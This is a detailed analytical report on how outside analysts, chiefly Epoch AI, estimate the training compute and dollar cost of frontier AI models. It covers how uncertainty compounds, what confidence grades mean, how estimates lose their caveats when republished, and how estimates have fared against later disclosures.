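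Epoch AI links its entry for the model to a notebook of calculations, which relies on secondhand reports for the number of chips. SemiAnalysis had suggested 14 SuperPods, or about 57,000 chips, and The Information reported that Google had gathered 77,000 for Gemini. The notebook assumes a utilization of 40 to 60 percent, and its code allows one to six months of training. A TPUv4 has a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives:

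66,000 chips × 2.45 months × 2.63 million seconds per month × 275 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.49 ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The notebook's own hardware estimate is about 6 × 10²⁵, based on a duration of one to six months. Its written explanation, however, gives a duration of three to six months, which would raise the estimate to about 1 × 10²⁶. The assumed utilization may also be too high, since Epoch AI's usual range is 30 to 50 percent. Using that range with the original one to six months lowers the estimate to about 4.5 × 10²⁵.

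Epoch AI then combined the hardware estimate with one imputed from benchmark scores to reach its published figure of 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Since this figure is lower than the hardware estimate, the benchmark estimate was presumably lower still. If the two had equal weight on a logarithmic scale, the benchmark estimate would have been about 4.2 × 10²⁵. With that weighting, replacing the hardware estimate with 1 × 10²⁶ would raise the combined figure to 6.5 × 10²⁵, so the inconsistency in the notebook could change the published figure by about 30 percent.

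The combined figure also fits the long-run trend. Epoch AI calculated that growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3's compute would put the largest model of December 2023 at 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a weak check because Gemini Ultra was in the data used to estimate that growth. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth rates between about three- and sevenfold a year, which would put that model anywhere from 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

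### From Gemini's compute to $30 million

Epoch AI lists an amortized cost of $30 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, in 2023 dollars. The formulas in Cottier and colleagues show roughly where this comes from. At 40 percent utilization, the compute converts to chip-hours as follows:

5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (275 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 126 million chip-hours

The price of the chip is harder to find because Google rents out TPUs but doesn't sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPUv4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture, working from the cost of parts for Nvidia's H100. This is probably too low because it leaves out the cost of designing the chip. They also estimated that a comparable Nvidia chip would have sold for about $12,100, which is probably too high because it includes Nvidia's markup. They used the geometric mean of the two figures, about $5,200.

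The rest of the server multiplies this by 1.64 and the network between servers by a further 1.23, which brings the cost to about $10,400 per chip. If the chips were two years old when training began, they had kept about 52 percent of that value, or $5,500 each. The study's depreciation rate of 0.322 a year then gives the value that the run used up:

$5,500 × (126 million chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours per year) × 0.322 ≈ $25 million

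Energy makes up 9 percent of such estimates on average, which would bring the total to about $28 million.

The result depends heavily on what a TPU costs Google. The hardware part falls to about $11 million at the manufacturing cost of $2,200 and rises to about $60 million at the Nvidia-equivalent price.

Using rental prices produces very different estimates. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which Epoch AI helped to produce, put Gemini Ultra at $191 million and GPT-4 at $78 million. GPT-4's rental figure is about twice its amortized cost of $40 million, but Gemini Ultra's is more than six times its amortized cost, probably because the amortized estimate uses something close to Google's production cost, while the rental price is what Google charges other companies. Gemini Ultra therefore appears cheaper than GPT-4 on amortized cost but more than twice as expensive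 at rental prices.

### How errors multiply

A cost estimate is mostly made by multiplying numbers together, so their errors multiply too. Suppose an analyst estimates 50 million chip-hours at $2 each, for a total of $100 million, and is 90 percent sure that the chip-hours and the price are each right to within a factor of three. If both were three times too low, the true cost would be $900 million. But if the errors are independent, they are unlikely to both be that large and in the same direction.

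For two independent errors with factors a and b, the combined factor is:

combined factor = e^√((ln a)² + (ln b)²)

This assumes that each error follows a *log-normal distribution*, which means that being three times too high is as likely as being three times too low. With both factors at three:

e^√(1.10² + 1.10²) = e^1.55 ≈ 4.7

The 90% interval for the cost therefore runs from about $21 million to $470 million. An interval extending a factor of nine either side of the central estimate, from $11 million to $900 million, would contain the true value about 98% of the time.

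Because the formula squares the logarithms, the largest errors dominate. Adding a third input uncertain by a factor of 1.3 would raise the combined factor only from 4.7 to 4.8. In the hardware estimate for Gemini Ultra, training duration accounts for more than 90% of the squared error. Learning when training began and ended would therefore have removed most of the uncertainty, even if the exact number of chips, which contributed little of it, had remained unknown.

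Cottier and colleagues used a simulation to combine a longer list of errors. They gave every input a distribution, in most cases log-normal. For the ratio of a server's cost to the cost of its chips, for instance, they set a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.1, although the three ratios they had calculated all lay between 1.54 and 1.69. The simulation repeatedly drew a value for every input and calculated the cost. They then rescaled the results so that the median was 1 and read off the middle 90 percent:

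| Quantity | Nvidia-type chips (GPUs) | Google's TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost of the hardware | 0.5 to 2 times the estimate | 0.2 to 4 times |
| Amortized cost plus energy | 0.3 to 4 times | 0.2 to 5 times |

The most important inputs were chip-hours, uncertain by a factor of three, and chip price, uncertain by a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs. Entering only these in the formula above gives a combined uncertainty factor of 3.7 for GPUs and 5.9 for TPUs. Both are close to the simulated results for amortized cost, so the remaining inputs add little uncertainty.

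Gemini Ultra's amortized cost is estimated at $30 million, with an interval of $6 million to $150 million. The $191 million figure is for the rental cost, so it can fall outside this interval without contradicting it.

The study gives one uncertainty interval for all models trained on GPUs and another for all those trained on TPUs. But a developer's published chip-hours are much more reliable than a rumor, so the true uncertainty should be narrower for some models and wider for others.

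### When errors share a cause

The combined factor of 4.7 is too low if the same mistake affects both inputs. Suppose one anonymous source supplies both the number of chips and the length of the run, and exaggerates each threefold to make the project sound impressive. The chip-hour estimate is then nine times too high. If the two errors are only partly related, with a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the combined factor is about 6.7.

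Errors with a shared cause can also partly cancel. Suppose an analyst knows a model's compute but assumes the developer trained it on H100s, when it really used A100s. An H100 is about 3.2 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the analyst's estimate of chip-hours will be too low by a factor of 3.2. But the analyst will also use the H100's higher price. At $2 per H100-hour and $1 per A100-hour, the cost estimate is only about 37 percent too low.

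Estimates of related models often share errors. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been a larger version of it. It then estimated 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a bigger model. If the first estimate is too high, the others probably are too. A growth rate for Anthropic's compute calculated from all three would therefore mostly reflect Epoch AI's assumptions.

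### Using floors and ceilings

A statement that isn't enough to produce an estimate may still narrow the range. For example, Inflection's comparison with GPT-4 implies that Inflection-2.5 took 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10²⁵ to match the company's earlier model. This small change replaces a number that depends on the GPT-4 leak with one that the developer published. Epoch AI's separate table of costs still uses 8.0 × 10²⁴.

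Bounds help more when the original range is wide. Epoch AI inferred 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores, a method that can be wrong by a factor of five, so the range runs from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁶, or 25-fold. Dario Amodei's remark that the model cost "a few $10M's" raises the lower limit and reduces the upper one. Epoch AI converted a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and applying the same limits to Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrows the range to about ninefold. These limits are approximate because converting dollars into compute requires assumptions about price and utilization.

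A floor also raises the central estimate and the top of the range. Suppose an analyst estimates that a training run cost $40 million, with a 90% interval of $13 million to $120 million, and then learns from a reliable source that it cost more than $40 million. This rules out the lower half of the probability, so the remaining values become twice as likely. The central estimate rises to about $63 million, and the interval becomes roughly $42 million to $148 million. If the analyst kept $40 million as the central estimate, it would sit at the very bottom of the range still possible.

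A bound can be meaningfully compared with an estimate only if both cover the same costs. If a bound lies far outside the estimated range, the analyst should first check whether the two figures cover different costs, then whether one is wrong.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

If two independent estimates of the same quantity are each good to within a factor of three, averaging their logarithms gives a result good to within a factor of about 2.2. If both rest on the same leak, the error remains a factor of three. This is why Hotz's later figures and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 add little to the SemiAnalysis article.

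For Gemini Ultra, the hardware and benchmark estimates should count as separate evidence because one starts from reports about Google's chips and the other from test scores. SemiAnalysis also put the model at about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a June 2024 chart. That figure is close to the other two, but it shouldn't count as a third separate estimate because Epoch AI's hardware calculation already uses SemiAnalysis's chip count.

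Derived figures can also be mistaken for new evidence. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts Gemini Ultra's power demand at 35 megawatts. It calculates power from the assumed number of chips, so the figure can't confirm that number. Similarly, Epoch AI worked out Mistral Large's compute from the reported training cost and a cloud company's prices, so converting that compute back into dollars can't test whether the reported cost was right.

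Sometimes two kinds of evidence disagree too much for an average to make sense. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores. But the cluster size and running time in its analysis of OpenAI's spending imply 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilization, four times as much. Averaging the logarithms gives 1.3 × 10²⁶, which neither method supports. It would be better to consider which estimate is more likely to be wrong. The benchmark estimate is too low if GPT-4.5 gained less from its compute than the comparison models did, and the hardware estimate is too high if OpenAI used only part of the cluster. The hardware estimate probably deserves more weight, because satellite images partly support the cluster size and GPT-4.5 was an attempt to improve mainly through scale. Until better evidence appears, the published range should include both figures.

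## How are the estimates graded by confidence?

Epoch AI attaches a confidence grade to nearly every model in its database, so that readers can tell a published figure from an educated guess. Each grade stands for a 90% interval around the recorded value. For GPT-4's estimated compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the three possible grades would give these ranges:

| Grade | Error allowed in either direction | Range for GPT-4's compute (FLOP) | Matching range for its $40 million amortized cost |
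|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 7.0 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ | $13 million to $120 million |
| Likely | 10 times | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ | $4 million to $400 million |
| Speculative | about 31 times | 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 million to $1.2 billion |

The last column scales the cost in proportion to the compute and assumes the price of computing is known exactly. The factor of 31 comes from allowing an error of one and a half powers of ten. Epoch AI grades the GPT-4 estimate Speculative, so the top of its range is almost a thousand times the bottom.

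### How Epoch AI chooses a grade

Epoch AI bases each grade on which inputs it had to assume and how wrong each assumption could be. The grade is Confident if the developer reported the compute or everything needed to calculate it. Assuming the utilization doesn't lower the grade, because the usual values of 30 and 50 percent differ by less than a factor of two. Without this allowance, few estimates based on hardware could be Confident. The main measure of utilization is available for only 63 of 3,731 models, according to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields.

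The guide's example of a Confident entry is Meta's Llama 2 70B. Meta reported 1.72 million A100-hours, which at an assumed utilization of 40 percent gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The parameter formula gives 8.4 × 10²³, a difference of 9 percent, which is well within the threefold error that the grade allows.

MedBERT is an example of an estimate that may drop to Likely. Its unreported number format and other details of the arithmetic leave a fourfold uncertainty, which is just over the limit for Confident but within the tenfold error that Likely allows. The grade also depends on which value the analyst records, because the middle of a fourfold range would be wrong by at most a factor of two, which would fit within Confident.

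Speculative estimates depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for facts the developer never reported. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example because the details of its training time and hardware come from secondhand reports. *AI Models*, the main page of Epoch AI's database, also mentions developers who say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points.

### What changed in June 2024

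Epoch AI switched its confidence grades to 90% intervals on 19 June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. Its *Epoch Database Guide* from early 2024 had defined the grades without numbers. Confident meant that the analyst had made no significant assumptions, Likely meant that the analyst had assumed some inputs but had most of the key information, and Speculative meant that the estimate used multiple assumptions that could be wrong. Unverified marked entries that nobody had reviewed, and Wrong marked entries with known mistakes.

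The old definitions described how an analyst had made an estimate, and the new ones describe how large its error may be. An estimate with five small assumptions may still be accurate to within a factor of two, while a single bad assumption about the number of chips could make another wrong by a factor of 20. The new grades can also be tested once the true figures come out, since about nine in ten Confident values should be within a factor of three if the grades are accurate.

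But Epoch AI still picks a grade largely based on what information is missing, so the interval is a rule of thumb rather than a calculation for each model. The changelog also lists no regrading of existing entries, so some older models may still have grades chosen under the old wording.

### What the grade leaves out

The grade covers training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a poor grade because its dataset size is uncertain, even though cost depends on the compute.

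Empty fields don't count toward the grade, so it can also overstate how much is known about a model. The database has grades for 3,535 models but compute figures for only 1,429, so at least 2,106 graded models have no compute estimate. For those models, "Confident" may mean only that the developer published the number of parameters.

The grade doesn't depend on chip prices or on which costs are counted. Epoch AI lists costs for 225 models, and its example for Llama 2 70B is $1,102,561.19. That figure is given to the cent, although a Confident grade allows the compute behind it to be wrong by a factor of three. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* estimates about $3 million for the same model. Both figures could be right, because Epoch AI's is an amortized cost and Stanford HAI's uses rental prices.

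Epoch AI's separate estimate for xAI's Grok 4 has the opposite gap, with an interval for the price but none for the compute. It multiplies 246 million H100-hours by a rental price with a 90% interval of $1.90 to $2.20, which gives a central estimate of $490 million. If only the price were uncertain, the cost would be between $467 million and $541 million. But the chip-hours come largely from xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague". If the chip-hours could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the range would be about $160 million to $1.5 billion. A second calculation, based on depreciation and electricity, also gives $490 million. It uses the same assumptions about the training run, so its agreement with the first supports the price but not the chip-hours.

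### Is GPT-4's grade too wide?

Cottier and colleagues give a general interval for amortized costs of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-4's final run is $12 million to $160 million. The Speculative grade for its compute implies a cost range of $1.3 million to $1.2 billion, even before counting uncertainty about prices. Since the cost is calculated from the compute, it should not be much more certain than the compute.

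The two ranges differ because Cottier and colleagues assumed that chip-hours were accurate to within a factor of three for every model. That is the accuracy of a Confident estimate, but they applied it to a model that Epoch AI grades Speculative. The two ranges are incompatible when applied to GPT-4, though they cover somewhat different things. One describes a typical model trained on GPUs, and the other is a broad category for estimates that may be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

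The Speculative range is clearly too wide for GPT-4. Its upper end, 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is more than the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model trained on much faster chips. At 35 percent utilization, OpenAI would have needed about 725,000 A100s running for 95 days. At $15,000 each, those chips would have cost nearly $11 billion, about three quarters of Nvidia's annual data center revenue at the time. The lower end is only about twice GPT-3's compute. That much compute would have taken 1.7 million A100-hours and cost less than $2 million at $1 per hour, which is hard to reconcile with Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

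Cottier and colleagues' interval may be somewhat too narrow. The published accounts of GPT-4's hardware range only from 43 million to 90 million chip-hours, but most of them could come from the same leak. If the chip-hours are uncertain by a factor of five and the chip price by a factor of two, the combined factor is 5.8, and the cost is between $7 million and $230 million. This range seems more defensible than the other two.

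Epoch AI has not graded its GPT-4 estimate consistently. In its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it uses a different set of labels and grades the estimate "Low-precision". It uses "Speculative" there mostly for models with no compute figure.

### How the uncertainty gets lost

Epoch AI puts a small question mark beside Speculative models on its graph to warn users against treating the values as precise. However, the database's main page describes Confident records as "accurate within a factor of 3x" without mentioning that about one in ten should fall outside that range.

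More of the information about confidence is lost when other organizations republish the estimates. Stanford HAI worked with Epoch AI on the cost estimates in its 2025 report, which lists GPT-4 at "around $79 million" at rental prices. Stanford HAI calls the figures estimates and warns that companies' growing secrecy makes them harder to produce, but the report's chart shows a single number for each model, with no grade or range. The chart presents GPT-4's $79 million the same way as the $170 million for Llama 3.1-405B, although Meta published its model's size and training data and OpenAI did not.

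Stanford HAI's report presents some estimates without labeling them as estimates. It says that GPT-4o "required 38 billion petaFLOP", or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. A footnote explains that benchmark scores can stand in for missing data, but doesn't identify the models this applies to. The report also states that Gemini 1.0 Ultra took around 100 days to train, although Epoch AI allowed for one to six months in its calculation.

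The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training costs, but its carbon emissions figures have a similar problem. Stanford HAI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Epoch AI estimates 154,000 tons. Reporting five digits is hard to justify when the two estimates differ by a factor of about two.

Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) republishes Cottier and colleagues' costs with notes on depreciation, electricity and the exclusion of earlier experiments. It gives one cost per model, with no range or confidence grade. Its short description also calls the figure "the cost of developing the AI system", although according to the notes it covers only the final training run.

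News reports often calculate further figures from the estimates. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google spent on average 28 times as much on their latest flagship model as on its predecessor. That figure appears to be the average of three ratios from Stanford HAI's chart, about 20 for OpenAI, 57 for Meta and 7 for Google. If each cost is uncertain by a factor of three and the errors are independent, each ratio is uncertain by a factor of 4.7.

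Voronoi, a site for data charts, says that Stanford and Epoch AI estimated the costs, then states that "it cost over $78 million to train GPT-4". The word "over" presents a central estimate as a minimum.

Hugging Face's report on training costs, *AI's Never Just One Thing*, conveys more of the uncertainty by using marker shapes on its chart to show confidence. But its text gives Epoch AI's estimates of $218 million for Grok 3 and $334 million for GPT-4.5 without ranges. The inputs in Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending imply a cost of roughly $200 million to $750 million for GPT-4.5's final training run.

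An estimate can also be used as a unit of measurement. In an article for Epoch AI, Lee calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. If GPT-4's compute is as uncertain as a Speculative grade allows, the true number could be anywhere from less than one to about 700. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, so the comparison still gives a useful sense of scale, but a reader who took the grade literally could conclude almost nothing from it.

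### Alternatives to a single grade

Giving each model its own interval would avoid the jump from threefold to tenfold errors. It would also allow lopsided ranges for cases where a chip shortage rules out very high values or an executive's remark rules out low ones. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of Epoch AI's database, already has fields for lower and upper bounds on each model's compute. Epoch AI also publishes 90% intervals for how much computing leading developers use, according to its summary of its datasets.

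Epoch AI's confidence labels in this list seem to reflect the kind of evidence more than the width of the range. The range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet extends about a factor of three either side of the central estimate, as for a Confident value, but the estimate is labeled Low-precision. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is labeled Speculative, although its range is only fourfold from bottom to top. The ranges may also be too narrow, since an analyst has to judge each one separately and can easily be overconfident.

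Another option is to label each estimate with its method. Epoch AI's database does this for 1,449 models, which helps readers guess what kind of error to expect. But the label doesn't show how good the inputs were. The estimates for ImageGPT and GPT-4 both come from hardware and running time, but OpenAI published the chip-days for ImageGPT, while the figures for GPT-4 came from an anonymous leak.

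Intelligence analysts often rate the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of what it claims. Doing the same for training costs would separate two problems that a single grade combines. Altman was an excellent source on GPT-4's cost, but "more than $100 million" is vague. The $4.6 million reported for Kimi K2 Thinking is specific and plausible, but it came from an unnamed person. Such ratings would help an analyst decide which evidence to trust, but they can't be entered into a cost formula, which needs a numerical range. The most useful entry would therefore give a range, the method and a short note on the source.

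### Grades for the largest models

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, shows how little is known about the largest ones. It has 33 models, and 25 of them have a compute figure:

| Developer | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative, with a figure | Speculative, no figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
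| All others | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has a high-precision estimate, and all ten Speculative entries are theirs. Eight of those ten have no compute figure, so the Speculative label applies only to the claim that training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For instance, Epoch AI included GPT-4.1 because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models also passed the threshold.

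Even some of the high-precision labels look doubtful. GLM-4 has one, although its parameter count is an unsourced guess. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth also has one, although it was still in training when Epoch AI made its estimate.

The largest models of 2026 are even harder to assess. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the trend at the time suggested there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Because compute is growing about fivefold a year, developers have almost certainly carried out larger runs since Grok 4, but they have not released enough information for a public estimate.

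## How close have estimates come when the true figures were known?

Analysts have had few chances to check a cost estimate directly, because that requires a developer to publish both the computing it used and what it paid. Cottier and colleagues started with 276 models but tested their method on only two, both from 2022: OPT-175B, Meta's imitation of GPT-3, and BLOOM-176B, an open model whose developers had a grant of computing time.

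### The OPT and BLOOM tests

Meta's training log for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours of training at about $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster:

793.5 hours × $2,500 per hour = $1.98 million

BLOOM's reported cost of about $3 million includes experiments, so the cost of the final run has to be estimated. That run used 37.24 percent of the project's energy. If spending was proportional to energy use, the run cost about 37 percent of the €3 million grant, or roughly $1.2 million.

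| Model and pricing method | Estimate | Developer's figure | Estimate ÷ developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, cloud price | $1.5 million | $1.98 million | 0.76 |
| OPT-175B, amortized | $0.7 million | $1.98 million | 0.35 |
| BLOOM-176B, cloud price | $1.99 million | about $1.2 million | 1.7 |
| BLOOM-176B, amortized | $0.8 million or $0.9 million | about $1.2 million | 0.67 or 0.75 |

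The last row has two values because Cottier and colleagues give the amortized estimate as $0.8 million and then, a few lines later, as $900,000. They conclude that the amortized method came closer for BLOOM. That is true with either value, but $0.8 million is only slightly closer, since it is too low by a factor of 1.5 and the other method's estimate is too high by a factor of 1.7.

BLOOM's "true" cost is also uncertain. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, gives the whole project's cost as the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing. Taking 37 percent of that for the final run gives $0.7 million to $1.9 million. This range includes both amortized values, and its upper end is just below the cloud-price estimate.

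The cloud-price method both overestimated and underestimated costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) had recommended cloud prices as an upper bound on the actual cost, since they include the cloud company's profit. OPT is only a mild counterexample, because the recommendation applied especially to the full on-demand price, and Cottier and colleagues used the cheaper rate for a three-year commitment.

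The amortized method was too low both times, partly because the figures count different things. A bill for cluster time can cover the supplier's profit, the building and its staff, but the hardware's lost value includes none of these. Still, people regularly quote amortized figures as what a model "cost". If the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 were low by the same factors as these two, the comparable bill would be about $60 million to $113 million.

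Both developers' figures fall inside the 90% interval that Cottier and colleagues give for amortized costs, 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. This is limited reassurance, because the interval is wide mainly to allow for a threefold error in chip-hours, which were known in these cases. Cottier and colleagues put the main remaining uncertainty, the price of the chips, at a factor of two, but OPT's figure was 2.8 times the estimate. Either they were too confident about prices, or $2,500 an hour measures something other than depreciation and electricity. They suggest that Meta's hourly figure, which is only approximate in the log, may have been too high, or that the cluster cost more per hour than its chip count implies.

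BLOOM also allows a small test of the default utilization range, 30 to 50 percent. Its chips averaged 150 trillion FLOP/s, or 48 percent of the A100's peak. An analyst who knew only the compute and assumed the default range would have estimated between 0.96 and 1.6 times the real chip-hours. GPT-3's utilization, at 20 percent, was below the range.

These comparisons don't test the hardest step, which is inferring how much computing took place. Cottier and colleagues didn't have to do this because the developers had published their hardware and running times.

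### Can anyone test estimates of hidden compute?

A good test of benchmark imputation, which infers compute from test scores, would be easy to design. An analyst would take models with published compute, hide those figures, estimate them from the scores and report the errors. In its study of China, Epoch AI imputed compute for 11 models but reported no such errors. The study includes a cross-validation, but Epoch AI used it to choose between trend lines for compute over time, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the 11 values.

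Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the 11, is the nearest thing to a blind test, because Epoch AI imputed its compute before Dario Amodei wrote that the model had cost "a few $10M's". Epoch AI's published estimate, also imputed from benchmarks, is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it may not be the exact value used in the study. Assuming H100s with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 40 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour:

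3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 25 million chip-hours

25 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $51 million

If Amodei meant $20 million to $50 million, the estimate is between 1.0 and 2.5 times the true cost. Other reasonable assumptions move it a good deal:

| Chip | Utilization | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50% | $1.50 | $30 million |
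| H100 | 40% | $2 | $51 million |
| A100 | 40% | $1 | $80 million |
| H100 | 30% | $3 | $101 million |

The estimate therefore passes this test, but only loosely. Errors in compute and price could also cancel out. If the compute were half of Epoch AI's estimate and Anthropic paid $4 per chip-hour instead of $2, the cost would still be $51 million. If Amodei chose a low figure, the estimate is somewhat more accurate than it looks.

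The comparison also suggests that Epoch AI was right to use only models at least as efficient as Llama 3, because both cruder conversions from Sonnet's capability number miss Amodei's range by about a factor of two.

One successful estimate isn't enough to establish an error rate. The benchmark and hardware estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of four, but this gap can't count as a failure because OpenAI has confirmed neither figure.

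Estimates based on price and speed are even harder to check. Ege Erdil's guess that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 400 billion parameters fits the cost Amodei gave if all the parameters were active and Anthropic trained the model on 6 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. A model half that size trained on twice as many tokens would fit equally well.

Li's test of factual recall is the exception, because Li published its errors on open models, though these are errors in estimating parameter count rather than training compute.

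### Company totals that later disclosures checked

Forecasts and leaks about whole companies have been tested more often than estimates for single models, because companies eventually report totals. One of the oldest such forecasts is in a pitch deck from April 2023, in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over the following 18 months. Josh You, writing for Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's compute spending for all of 2023 at $433 million.

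The 18-month budget period ran to about September 2024, so a full comparison also needs part of 2024. If compute spending grew smoothly from $433 million in 2023 to the $6.8 billion reported for 2025, it would have been about $1.7 billion in 2024, though that figure is interpolated, not audited. Spreading the growth evenly over the months gives about $370 million for the last nine months of 2023 and $1.05 billion for the first nine of 2024. Anthropic would then have spent about $1.4 billion on compute alone, compared with its total budget of $1 billion for the period.

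This is fairly close for a startup's slides. It doesn't show how accurate the planned model's cost was, which the deck did not state. But the $433 million is a firm ceiling, so no model that Anthropic trained entirely in 2023 can have used $1 billion of compute.

Forecasts and leaks from 2025 did better:

| Quantity | Earlier figure | Later figure | Earlier ÷ later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending, April 2023 to September 2024 | $1 billion, all costs | about $1.4 billion, compute only (interpolated) | 0.7 |
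| Anthropic's revenue, first nine months of 2025 | $2.55 billion | $2.545 billion | 1.00 |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.585 billion | 0.98 |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2025 | more than $15 billion | about $17 billion | 0.9 |

The later revenue figures come from Anthropic's registration statement, as summarized in Sacra's *Anthropic*. The earlier full-year figure is a company projection from December 2025, which The Information reported and Epoch AI used in its breakdown of spending. Anthropic called the projection "optimistic", but it turned out slightly low. Eleven months of the year were already over, so an accurate projection was not hard to make.

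The nine-month estimate appeared in Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, a newsletter article based on information from people with direct knowledge of the companies' bills. The article mainly reported that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud through September 2025. The filing lists $4.381 billion for compute and infrastructure over the same months. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic also bought computing from other suppliers, but the total can't confirm the Amazon figure. Using the Amazon bill as an estimate of the total would have given a figure 39 percent too low.

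In the second half of 2025, Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* stated that OpenAI's cloud bill for the year would exceed $15 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. That puts 2025 spending at about $17 billion. However, "triple" is probably rounded, and if the multiple were 3.5, 2025 spending would be about $14 billion, slightly below Epoch AI's minimum.

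Anthropic's filing also provides a check on how well outsiders can estimate the split of a company's compute spending. An analyst starting from its revenue and a gross margin of 60 to 80 percent would have concluded that research and development (R&D) took between 27 and 64 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion in compute spending went to R&D and that the share for serving customers was an estimated less than one-third. Other accounts of the filing leave out this split.

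The R&D share was therefore above one half, and above two thirds if the bill had no other large component. An estimate that assumed a 60 percent margin would have been barely half of the true R&D spending, or less. The new information also raises the estimate for Anthropic's final training runs. If they used 9.6 percent of R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, they cost at least $430 million in those six months, and at least $570 million with an R&D share of two thirds. The 9.6 percent figure has not been tested for either company.

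Long-range forecasts have a mixed record. In January 2023, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost* forecast that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Later estimates for the largest known runs of that period are about $390 million for GPT-4.5 and $490 million for Grok 4. Although this compares one estimate with another, the forecast came much closer than a mechanical extrapolation would have. Starting from the most expensive run then known and applying the growth rate fitted to all systems gives only about $100 million by mid-2025. The better forecast included adjustments that its author described as partly intuitive.

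### Which kinds of evidence have passed a test?

No one has been able to properly test the leaked technical details behind most GPT-4 estimates, because OpenAI has never published the figures. Executives' statements have barely been tested either. Altman's remark that OpenAI waited six months before releasing GPT-4 implies that training ended in September 2022, while Cottier and colleagues, citing OpenAI's technical report, give August. The dates are close, which supports his recall of the timing but not his cost figure of "more than $100 million".

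| Evidence or step | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute from published technical figures | Two routes compared for Llama 2 70B | 9 percent apart |
| Price of known chip-hours | OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B | 0.35 to 1.7 times the developer's figure |
| Leaked technical details | None against official figures | Unknown |
| Executives' cost statements | None against accounts for the same model | Unknown |
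| Compute from benchmark scores | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a vague remark | 1.0 to 2.5 times the disclosed cost |
| Compute from price and speed | None | Unknown |
| Parameter count from factual recall | Open models, each left out in turn | Within a factor of three for 86 percent |
| Leaked or projected company totals | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Within about 10 percent |
| Final runs' share of a company's R&D | None against internal accounts | Unknown |

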